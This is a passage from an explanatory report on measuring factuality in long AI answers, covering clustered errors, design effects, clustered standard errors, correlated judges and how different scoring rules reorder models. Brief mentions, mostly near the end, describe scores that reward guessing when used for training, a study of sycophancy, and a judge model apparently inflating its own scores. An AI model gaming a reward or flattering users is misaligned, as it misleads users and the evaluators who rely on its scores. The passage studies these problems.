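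C6 depends on C3 only for its relevance, so it needs no direct effect. Tests have no equivalent of C6 because the examiner decides what is relevant by choosing the questions.

All these models need someone to decide which items affect which, and the number of possible links grows quickly (ten claims form 45 pairs). The results can also be unstable. In *Modeling Local Item Dependencies in Item Response Theory*, Tuerlinckx and De Boeck (1998) studied yes-or-no answers to a Polish questionnaire from people who couldn't understand it, so little but the answers themselves could explain any pattern. They found links that made sense in the first part of the questionnaire but could not confirm them for the whole.

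### Is an answer a testlet?

An answer resembles a testlet in some ways, with its claims as the questions. Several of the causes on Yen's list have close counterparts. Claims share a topic as questions share a passage, some claims elaborate on earlier ones, and one judge may misjudge several claims for the same reason. The repeated claims that a splitter produces are a clear case of surface dependence.

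The comparison with educational testing fails because a language model writes its own questions. Suppose 90% of one language model's claims are true and 60% of another's are. In the Rasch model, ability minus difficulty is then 2.2 units for the first and 0.4 for the second. The second may be less able. But if its claims are 1.8 units harder, the two are equally able, and if they are harder still, the second is more able. The results fit all three explanations equally well, and more answers of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

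Pupils on an adaptive test also face different questions, but the examiner has usually estimated the difficulty of each one beforehand. An evaluator could try something similar with claims. Many biographies of Lind will give a birthplace, so the evaluator could treat "Where was she born?" as a shared question and estimate its difficulty. This would work for common details, but many claims will appear in only one answer. Models may also leave out a birthplace when they are unsure of it, and a list of claims doesn't show omissions the way a test shows blanks that an examiner can mark. The question would then look easier than it is, because the models most likely to get it wrong would have skipped it.

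The items in a model's answer also depend on whether its earlier claims are correct. A pupil who names the wrong thief still gets the same next question as everyone else. But if a model had correctly written that Lind won no prizes, C4, C5 and C6 would not exist, and its answer would have fewer and different items. Wainer and Kiely's definition rules this out by requiring the paths through a testlet to be fixed in advance.

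An evaluator can avoid these problems by checking every model's answer against one fixed list of the facts a good answer should contain, so that all the models face the same questions. The 102 research questions in *Mr.LHDR* are close to testlets in the original sense, since each has a set of findings with known links. An evaluator could apply any of the three remedies to them, although the 25 systems tested so far may be too few to estimate the more complicated statistical models well.

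A checklist, however, gives zero both to a model that omits the birthplace and to one that gets it wrong, although only the second makes a false claim. Like the expert-written lists for office documents, it also misses false claims about anything not listed.

### What still works for free-form answers

Some testing methods need no estimate of difficulty. Following Rosenbaum's separation between bundles, an evaluator could treat answers to unrelated prompts as separate pieces of evidence, even when the claims within each answer are linked. The evaluator can then calculate a margin of error from the variation between answers instead of counting every claim as independent. This doesn't hold if the prompts share a topic or a source.

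Giving every model the same prompts also helps, because it stops one model from getting prompts about famous people while another gets prompts about obscure ones. Comparing two models prompt by prompt removes the difference in difficulty that comes from the prompts. The claims can still differ in difficulty because each model determines which claims it makes.

An evaluator can also estimate direct effects by comparing how often dependent claims are true when their parents are true and when their parents are false. This comparison is pointless for C5, because logic already gives the answer. It is more useful for weak links, such as that between birthplace and nationality. A difference could still come from how well the model knows the topic, but comparing several answers from one model about the same person would reduce that problem.

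The military's experience with its shortened passages is a reason not to remove links by keeping only one claim from each bundle. The remaining claims would be closer to independent, but most would be broad, such as that someone won a prize, so the score would no longer measure whether the model gets the details right.

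## How strongly do errors cluster within answers, and what does that do to error bars?

A hundred answers with 35 claims each contain 3,500 claims, but they provide less evidence than 3,500 unrelated claims if errors cluster in a few answers. Errors can cluster because one false claim leads to another, or because the model knows little about some subjects. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first explanation directly.

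### Planting an error in the first sentence

One study asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The study's checker consults Wikipedia, then searches the web for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with most human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 70% for FActScore's checker.

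To see whether errors spread, Zhao and colleagues marked each false claim in an answer as 1 and each true claim as 0. They then measured how strongly each value correlates with the value *k* places later:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\,d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of claims, and each *d* is a claim's mark minus the average mark in that answer. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart.

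They also planted errors. For example, when a biography began by saying that Harrison Ford was born on July 13, 1942, they changed the date to July 14, 1943 and had GPT-4o write the rest again. The table shows precision for each part of the biography.

| First sentence | First sentence itself | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With a planted error | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

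The planted error in the date of birth barely affected what followed. But few other claims in a biography depend on the exact date, so such errors are a weak test of whether mistakes spread. An invented prize would be a better test, because a model might go on to describe the ceremony.

Two further experiments tested other possible causes of the decline. In one, GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career after a section on their early life. Lengthening the earlier section from about 100 to 400 words barely changed the precision of the career section, which fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. In the other, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics, comparing equal amounts of text on the same topics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that in a long answer the model runs out of facts it knows well and has to include less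 certain ones. All of these results come from GPT-4o, an older model.

### Later evidence that errors do spread

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a much stronger connection between neighbouring claims in answers from small open models. A Claude model with web search checked the claims. The table shows how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. "Mixed" answers contain at least one true and one false claim.

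| Model | All answers, after a true claim | All answers, after a false claim | Mixed answers, after a true claim | Mixed answers, after a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44% | 84% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 33% | 75% | 39% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 65% | 29% | 50% |

Much of the difference in the first two columns comes from subjects on which nearly all of a model's claims are false. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes the extreme cases and halves the gap for the 8B model, from 42 points to 21. Some of the remaining gap could reflect differences between subjects, since an answer with one false claim in twenty and an answer with nineteen in twenty both count as mixed.

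Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models, because the ratio between the two rates in mixed answers rises from 1.08 to 1.71. But the gap between the rates is almost the same for the three larger models (20 or 21 percentage points). The ratio keeps rising because bigger models make fewer errors after a true claim.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also disagrees with Zhao and colleagues. It altered the text that models had to continue and found that earlier errors strongly affected whether later statements were correct. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced chains of errors in agents that search and write reports. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work. Errors probably spread more in tasks like these, where each step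 uses earlier results, than in a biography, where most facts don't depend on each other.

### Why the neighbour correlation is not enough

Clustering affects error bars through the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike in correctness two claims from the same answer are than two claims from different answers. For a given correlation, the effect is the same whether errors cluster because one error leads to others or because the subject is obscure.

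The correlation of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found measures whether errors sit next to each other within an answer. Unlike an intraclass correlation, it doesn't measure whether some answers are worse throughout, because their formula subtracts each answer's own average. Suppose 5% of the claims are false in half of a model's answers and 35% in the other half, with the errors in random positions. The neighbour correlation would be about zero, but the intraclass correlation would be 0.14, because differences between answers account for 14% of the total variation (0.0225 out of 0.16). The neighbour formula is also undefined for an answer with no errors, since it would divide zero by zero.

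### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator has *k* answers with *m* claims each. Each claim's score has variance σ², and two claims from the same answer have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. The variance of the number of true claims in one answer is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the answers are independent of one another, the variances of their totals add up. Dividing the sum by the square of the number of claims gives the variance of the average:

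$$\frac{k \cdot m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{(km)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The fraction on the right is the variance the average would have if all the claims were independent. The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

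Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent claims that would give the same precision. The table applies this to 100 answers of 35 claims each, with 90% of the claims true.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of claims | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,500 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 2,083 | ±1.3 |
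| 0.1 | 4.4 | 795 | ±2.1 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 449 | ±2.8 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 100 | ±5.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the margin of error, because each claim is correlated with the 34 others in its answer. With a correlation of 1, every answer is entirely true or entirely false, so it provides only as much information as a single claim.

The formula also shows why an evaluator should collect more answers instead of longer ones. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the length of each answer to 70 claims raises the effective number of claims only from 795 to 886, while doubling the number of answers raises it to 1,591.

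The way an answer is split into claims can also make a score look more precise than it is. If a splitter produced every claim twice, an evaluator who treated the claims as independent would count 7,000 of them and report a margin of 0.7 points. The true margin would still be 2.1 points, because the copies add no information.

### How large is the correlation for claims?

Nobody appears to have published an intraclass correlation for the claims in long answers. Anyone with a set of verdicts can calculate one, as long as the data show which answer each claim came from. Let answer *i* have *n*ᵢ claims, of which a share *p*ᵢ are true, and let *p* be the share of all *N* claims that are true. The calculation compares the variation between the *k* answers with the variation within them:

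$$B = \frac{\sum_i n_i(p_i-p)^2}{k-1}, \qquad W = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,p_i(1-p_i)}{N-k}, \qquad \rho = \frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W}$$

Here *m* is the number of claims per answer. If the answers differ in length, the average is a reasonable approximation.

For example, suppose four answers contain ten claims each, of which 10, 10, 9 and 5 are true. Overall, 85% of the claims are true. *B* is 0.567 and *W* is 0.094, so the correlation is 0.33. Four answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the released data are much larger. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), for instance, includes verdicts on each claim in answers from 18 AI agents to 230 financial questions.

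The closest published figures come from Chakrabarti, whose statistical model gives each answer its own baseline for how likely its claims are to be true. On 401 general-knowledge prompts, the standard deviation of these baselines was between 1.1 and 1.7 on the log-odds scale, depending on the language model. If the baselines follow a normal distribution, the intraclass correlation is roughly 0.17 to 0.33.

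The correlation may be lower for more accurate models. Qwen3 32B had a standard deviation of 1.2 and about 75% of its claims were true, which implies a correlation of 0.19. If 95% of its claims had been true, with the same standard deviation, the correlation would be about 0.09. A value near 0.1 is therefore a plausible guess for an accurate model, but this guess is based on results from small models and verdicts that no person checked.

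### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator doesn't need to know the intraclass correlation to calculate a correct margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for benchmarks that ask several questions about each passage. For claims, let *s*ᵢ꜀ be 1 if claim *i* in answer *c* is true and 0 if it is false, and let *s̄* be the average over all *n* claims. Then

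$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each answer before squaring them. If 90% of all claims are true, an answer with 35 claims is expected to have 31.5 true ones. An answer with 35 true claims is 3.5 above this and adds 12.25 to the sum. An answer with only 21 is 10.5 below and adds 110.25, so a few very bad answers can account for most of the uncertainty.

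Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages, and MGSM has the same math problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
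| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring each ratio gives the design effect, from which we can roughly estimate the intraclass correlation: about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. RACE-H needs little correction partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. A long answer with 35 claims would need a larger correction at the same correlation.

FActScore avoids the problem if the evaluator treats each answer's percentage as one observation, rather than pooling the claims and using the formula for independent ones. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those percentages divided by the square root of the number of answers. With a correlation of 0.1, the percentages for the 100 answers in the earlier example would have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, which again gives a margin of 2.1 points.

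The bootstrap is an alternative that repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the score. When claims are linked, it has to draw whole answers. *AgenticFinBench* resamples whole questions, and so does *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which asks each question in several paraphrases. The bootstrap is useful for scores such as F1@K, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

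Correcting for clustering sometimes makes only a modest difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, with six pairs for each set of background papers. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, and the most common ranking of the models stayed the same. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no change for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, because users rarely enter the same prompt twice.

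In other cases, ignoring the links makes error bars much too narrow. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using the same 350 prompts across models and settings. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.171, so the 8,830 responses gave only about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. According to the paper, its published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, though its main findings hold after correction.

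### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for another, and an evaluator can use this to compare models more precisely. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each question and then finding the standard error of those differences. In terms of each model's own standard error and the correlation *r* between their scores,

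$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Suppose two models' scores each have a margin of error of 2.1 points. If the models answered different prompts, the margin for the difference between their scores would be about 3.0 points. If they answered the same prompts and their scores correlated at 0.5, the margin would be 2.1 points. A difference of 2.5 points would be statistically significant only in the paired comparison.

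Claims in long answers can't be paired in this way, because each model writes its own. An evaluator can still pair the answers by subtracting one model's precision from the other's on each prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, then by Miller's sample-size formula the evaluator would need about 220 prompts to detect a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time.

Evaluators should also treat clustering differently when they compare models on the same prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. But because every model answered every prompt, the shared difficulty of the prompts cancelled out when the researchers compared models. Applying the design effect to those comparisons would have made the margins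 of error too wide.

Even after pairing by prompt, the differences between two models' scores can cluster by topic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. For nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, the median intraclass correlation of the differences was only 0.001, but with groups that large, even this gave a design effect of 1.9. One pair had a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5, because most of the gap between the two models came from a few subjects. A set of biography prompts could have the same problem if one model were much better on, say, athletes.

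### Dependence between questions and between criteria

Separate benchmark questions show little local dependence. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 3,000 models to calculate *Q*₃, the correlation left between two questions after accounting for ability. The average *Q*₃ was between 0.002 and 0.011 on five benchmarks. After they adjusted for the average, between 0.2% and 2.1% of question pairs had values above 0.20, a common sign of dependence. TruthfulQA had the largest share of these pairs. They suggest that the linked pairs share a topic or template.

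These low values are weak evidence about claims in long answers, because the benchmarks consist mostly of unrelated questions. Even a small average correlation can matter in a long test. Over 100 questions, an average of 0.011 would roughly double the variance of a model's score at a given ability.

Rubric criteria are a closer comparison, because a judge applies all of them to the same answer. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimated each answer's overall quality and then checked whether verdicts on pairs of criteria were still related after accounting for that quality. Quality explained between 73% and 85% of the dependence, measured by how much knowing one verdict helps predict another. The remaining dependence was concentrated in pairs with similar wording. The share of pairs with leftover dependence exceeded chance by 3.4 to 11.9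 percentage points among the most similar pairs and was within 0.7 points of chance among the least similar.

This suggests that removing near-duplicate claims would eliminate much of the dependence that remains after accounting for an answer's quality. Clustered standard errors would still be needed, because differences in quality between answers also cause errors to cluster.

### Nine judges, about two votes

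The same arithmetic applies to judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

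$$\frac{9}{1+(9-1)\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The denominator is the design effect, with judges in place of claims. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. If the judges had made the same kinds of errors independently, it would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number with independent errors is less than one.

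Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Judges might agree for better reasons on claims with a clear answer. However, nine judges were again worth about two independent judges on a test in which they chose the better of two responses.

Clustered standard errors account for only some of the judges' mistakes. If a judge misreads one page and wrongly rejects ten claims in an answer, that answer's score drops and the margin of error widens. But if a judge accepts a certain kind of false claim in every answer, all the scores rise and the margin doesn't reflect the error. Collecting more answers would only shrink the margin around the wrong value. Adding judges that make the same mistake wouldn't correct the value either, so an evaluator needs human labels to measure the bias.

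## Do the scoring choices change which model looks more truthful?

Two scoring rules can rank two models in opposite orders even if every verdict is correct and the evaluator has unlimited answers. Suppose model A writes answers of 40 claims with 2% wrong, and model B writes answers of 10 claims with 4% wrong. A leads on precision, 98% to 96%. But if errors are independent, B leads on the share of answers without any errors, 66% (0.96¹⁰) to 45% (0.98⁴⁰).

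Precision depends on errors per claim, while an all-or-nothing score depends on errors per answer. Model A makes half as many errors per claim as model B but writes four times as many claims, so it averages 0.8 errors per answer, compared with 0.4 for B.

Links between claims can reverse the order again. Suppose A's claims come in groups of four that are all right or all wrong together, such as a prize, its year, the reason for it and the ceremony. Each answer then has ten groups, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, so 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of A's answers are free of errors. A now leads on both measures if B's claims stay independent, although A's precision is still 98%. But if B's claims came in two such groups of five, 92% of its answers would be free of errors, and B would lead on that measure again.

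F1@K, which combines precision with the number of true claims, gives a third comparison. If an answer has *n* claims, of which *S* are true, and *S* is no larger than the target *K*, precision is *S*/*n* and recall is *S*/*K*, so the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+K}$$

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 96% |
| Error-free answers, independent errors | 45% | 66% |
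| Error-free answers, A's claims in groups of four | 82% | 66% |
| F1@K with *K* = 10 | 99% | 96% |
| F1@K with *K* = 40 | 98% | 38% |

A leads on F1@K at every target *K* because it is more precise and makes more true claims. The target can change which model leads when the longer answers are less accurate. Suppose a model C also writes 40 claims but gets 10% of them wrong. B leads C by 96% to 95% when *K* is 10, but C leads by 95% to 91% when *K* is 11 and by 90% to 38% when *K* is 40.

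### Choosing the target

Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K in 2024 along with SAFE, a pipeline that checks claims with Google Search, and LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. The evaluator has to choose *K*, the number of true claims a complete answer needs. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instead sets *K* for each task to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested.

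This avoids an arbitrary choice, but a model's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding several models that write long answers would raise *K* and lower the scores of models that write short ones. The example of B and C shows that a small change in *K* can reverse the order of two models.

F1@K also encourages guessing. Suppose a model considers adding one more claim, with a chance *q* of being true. While the answer is below the target, the expected score rises if

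$$\frac{2(S+q)}{n+1+K} > \frac{2S}{n+K}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{S}{n+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}$$

With *K* at 40, B scores 38%, so adding any claim with more than a 19% chance of being true would raise its expected score. Under plain precision, a new claim would need more than a 96% chance of being true, because 96% of B's existing claims are true. Under an all-or-nothing score, adding any claim that might be false lowers the expected score. These incentives matter little when an evaluator scores existing models once, but a great deal if developers train on the score.

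### One false claim, or one very doubtful one

If *N* answers each have a list of claims *A*ᵢ, the all-or-nothing score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{a \in A_i}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

The product is 1 only if every claim in the answer is supported. FACTS Grounding applies this rule, although its evaluator doesn't need to store a list of claims for the judge to give a verdict. An answer that makes no claims also gets full credit, because a product with no factors equals 1. This is another reason FACTS needs its separate check on whether an answer meets the user's request.

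A softer version uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts and combines these with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of their product. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the result is 0.76, between the ordinary average (0.87) and the harmonic mean (0.51). With yes-or-no verdicts, the geometric mean gives the same result as the all-or-nothing rule, because a single zero makes the product zero.

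Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use this mean to check whether a text is faithful to its source. They split the source into passages of several sizes, and a small model estimates the probability that each passage supports or contradicts each claim. A claim's score is its highest probability of support across the passages minus its highest probability of contradiction. If any claim scores zero or lower, they set the mean to zero and flag the text.

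This means a tiny difference in one claim's score can decide whether the text passes. In the example with nine good claims, a tenth claim that scored 0.01 would leave the mean at 0.60, above the threshold of 0.5, but one that scored zero would make the text fail. A long text is more likely to contain a claim that scores zero, so the cutoff penalises length just as an all-or-nothing score does.

The method caught 96% to 100% of unfaithful summaries of news articles, depending on which language model split them into claims, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. When the same small model compared each whole summary with the whole article, it caught only 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 17% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Splitting the summary and dividing up the article could both have contributed to the difference. Oukelmoun and colleagues were testing a detector,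 so their results don't show how the geometric mean would rank models.

### When silence costs less than error

F1@K counts how many true claims an answer makes, whatever they are about. GAMUT, the benchmark of questions about photographs from Chen and colleagues, instead measures whether an answer contains particular facts. Each question has about 15 checks, which experts verified, and the judge decides whether the answer meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each one. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with these verdicts, the score is

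$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

GAMUT calculates this separately for critical, valuable and background facts, then combines the three scores with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Suppose a model's answer meets six of ten checks and omits the rest, for a score of 60%. Guessing one of the missing facts would raise the score to 70% if the guess is right and lower it to 36% if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 70%. GAMUT therefore rewards caution more than F1@K does, but it still doesn't reward an empty answer.

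The checks also allow for questions with many acceptable answers. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient and seven are acceptable, one critical check requires any two of them, and each dish also has its own less important check. A longer answer can therefore score higher without anyone having to set one target length for every question.

The table uses the published verdicts to compare completeness and error for the eight proprietary models. The last column gives the share of checks that a model's answers contradicted, counting only the checks they addressed.

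| Model | GAMUT score | Contradicted, of all checks | Contradicted, of checks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 3.4% | 7.4% |

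GPT-4o has the lowest GAMUT score of the eight models but the second-lowest share of contradicted checks, because its answers did not address 54% of the checks. When unaddressed checks are excluded, it has the fourth-lowest share. The GAMUT score orders 13 of the 28 possible pairs of models differently from the share of all checks contradicted, and eight pairs differently from the share of addressed checks contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest share of contradictions on both measures but comes third on the GAMUT score because it left out more than the two best Gemini models.

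The six open-weight models scored lower than all eight of these and also contradicted more of the checks. So the choice of measure matters much more when comparing models of similar strength than when comparing strong models with weak ones. None of these figures includes false claims about facts that aren't on the list.

### Changes in level and changes in order

A scoring choice can raise or lower every model's score without changing which is best. For instance, most ways of splitting the 2023 biographies kept 12 models in nearly the same order. Leaving out irrelevant claims raised three systems' FActScores by 6 to 14 points without changing their order.

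Changing the judge had a similar effect on GAMUT. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for each model differed by no more than two points. The open-weight judge Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini's but kept roughly the same order. Chen and colleagues conclude that no judge favoured its own answers. That seems right for Gemini and Claude but doubtful for Qwen, which raised its own score by 11.0 points, more than any other model's, and moved itself ahead of GPT-4o. It also raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 9.3 points, moving it up two places, while the Llama models gained about 4 or 5 points.

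Changing the task can reorder models too. When Chen and colleagues named the subject of each photograph in the question, every model's score rose, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 6.8 points while GPT-4o gained 22.3. Opus 4.8 fell from third to fifth, behind the older Opus 4.6, though the overall ranking stayed fairly similar.

### Sixteen models on six tasks

Song and colleagues compared 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on six tasks, with 50 answers per model on each task. GPT-4o came first with an average F1@K of 66.5%. The target number of claims, which was the median for each task, ranged from 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of people's requests to ChatGPT, to 32 for LongFact.

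The effect of length is clearest in two versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version averaged 56.0% and came seventh, while the November version averaged 43.5% and came thirteenth. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16 and so lowered recall. Because the score depends on recall as well as truthfulness, the drop does not by itself show that the newer version invented more.

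Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between each task and the average of all six ranged from 0.56 for ShareGPT to 0.83 for biographies. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because every task contributes to the average.

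Rankings agree less when two tasks are compared directly. Biographies and ShareGPT put 36 of the 120 pairs of models in opposite orders, which gives a τ of about 0.4. The second version of Mistral 7B moved the most, from eleventh on biographies to first on ShareGPT. Part of this disagreement is probably chance, because each task had only 50 answers and 11 of the 16 models scored between 48% and 55% on ShareGPT. Still, an evaluator who wants to know which model is more truthful in general shouldn't rely on biographies alone.

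A faster version of the same score can also differ from the original on individual answers while giving a similar overall ranking. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to list and check all the claims in an answer in one step. The model took less than a sixth of the time VeriScore needs. Of the claims VeriScore extracted, it gave 66% the same verdict and 18% a different one, and it missed 15%.

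The two scores correlated at 0.80 across answers and at 0.94 across models, probably because many of the disagreements cancel out when each model's scores are averaged. Some models still changed places in the ranking in a test on 100 prompts, but the open-weight models stayed clearly separate from the closed ones.

The published formulas also differ in which claims they count towards the target, *K*. VeriScore counts only true claims, while VeriFastScore counts all of them. Suppose *K* is 20, one answer makes ten true claims, and another makes the same ten plus ten false ones. VeriScore gives the first answer 67% and the second 50%. VeriFastScore gives both 67%, so adding the false claims doesn't lower the score.

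### Wrong claims and answers with an error

OpenAI's system cards contain the most direct test of whether a rate per claim and a rate per answer rank models alike. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, gives both for four models answering prompts typical of ChatGPT:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
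|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two measures agree on first and second place but not on third. o3 has a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o but a higher share of answers with a major error. This could be because o3 makes more claims per answer. The published figures imply about 8.8 for o3 and 7.8 for GPT-4o. If errors were independent, about 70% of o3's answers and 66% of GPT-4o's would contain at least one error of any kind.

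Chance could explain it too, since the gaps are only 0.2 and 1.4 points and the chart has no margins of error. Grading mistakes could also easily account for gaps this small, because the grader's verdicts matched people's on 75% of claims. The card's two rates are also hard to compare, because the rate per claim includes minor errors and the rate per answer doesn't. This is partly why the reported shares of answers are far below 70%, and clustering of errors in the same answers may be another reason. Separating the two effects would require the share of claims with a major error, or the verdicts grouped by answer.

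OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the same two measures. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures for the thinking models:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both measures rank the models in the same order here, but they show different amounts of improvement for the newest model. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of wrong claims fell by 47% and the share of answers with a major error fell by 34%. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.2 reports a similar 30% drop in answers with errors. In the earlier card, answers with a major error fell more than wrong claims did. GPT-5 thinking had 78% fewer answers with a major error than o3 and made 65% fewer wrong claims.

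Error rates can be compared between models within a card, but not across cards. GPT-5 thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in the first card to 1.1% in the figures for the second, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If its answers still had seven or eight claims each, a rate of 1.1% would mean about eight wrong claims per hundred answers, and nearly all of them would have to be major and in separate answers to reach 7.3%. More likely, the answers grew longer or the grader started to list more claims. OpenAI also notes that its comparisons use the latest versions of older models.

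*RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, shows a wider gap between overall quality and freedom from error. o3 was among the best models by total score, but 10 of its 15 answers contained an invented detail. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B had lower totals, mostly because they left things out, but each invented details in only seven answers. Grok 4 had a top score and invented details in only six. With 15 questions, a difference of three answers is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles GPT-4o's on GAMUT.

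### Training on the score

The choice of scoring rule matters more when a developer uses the score as a reward, because the model learns to write whatever scores well. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared an all-or-nothing reward with a claim-level one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and 4B, on requests people had made to chatbots.

Their own reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and web documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the whole answer at once. The claim-level reward is based on VeriScore, which looks for support for each claim.

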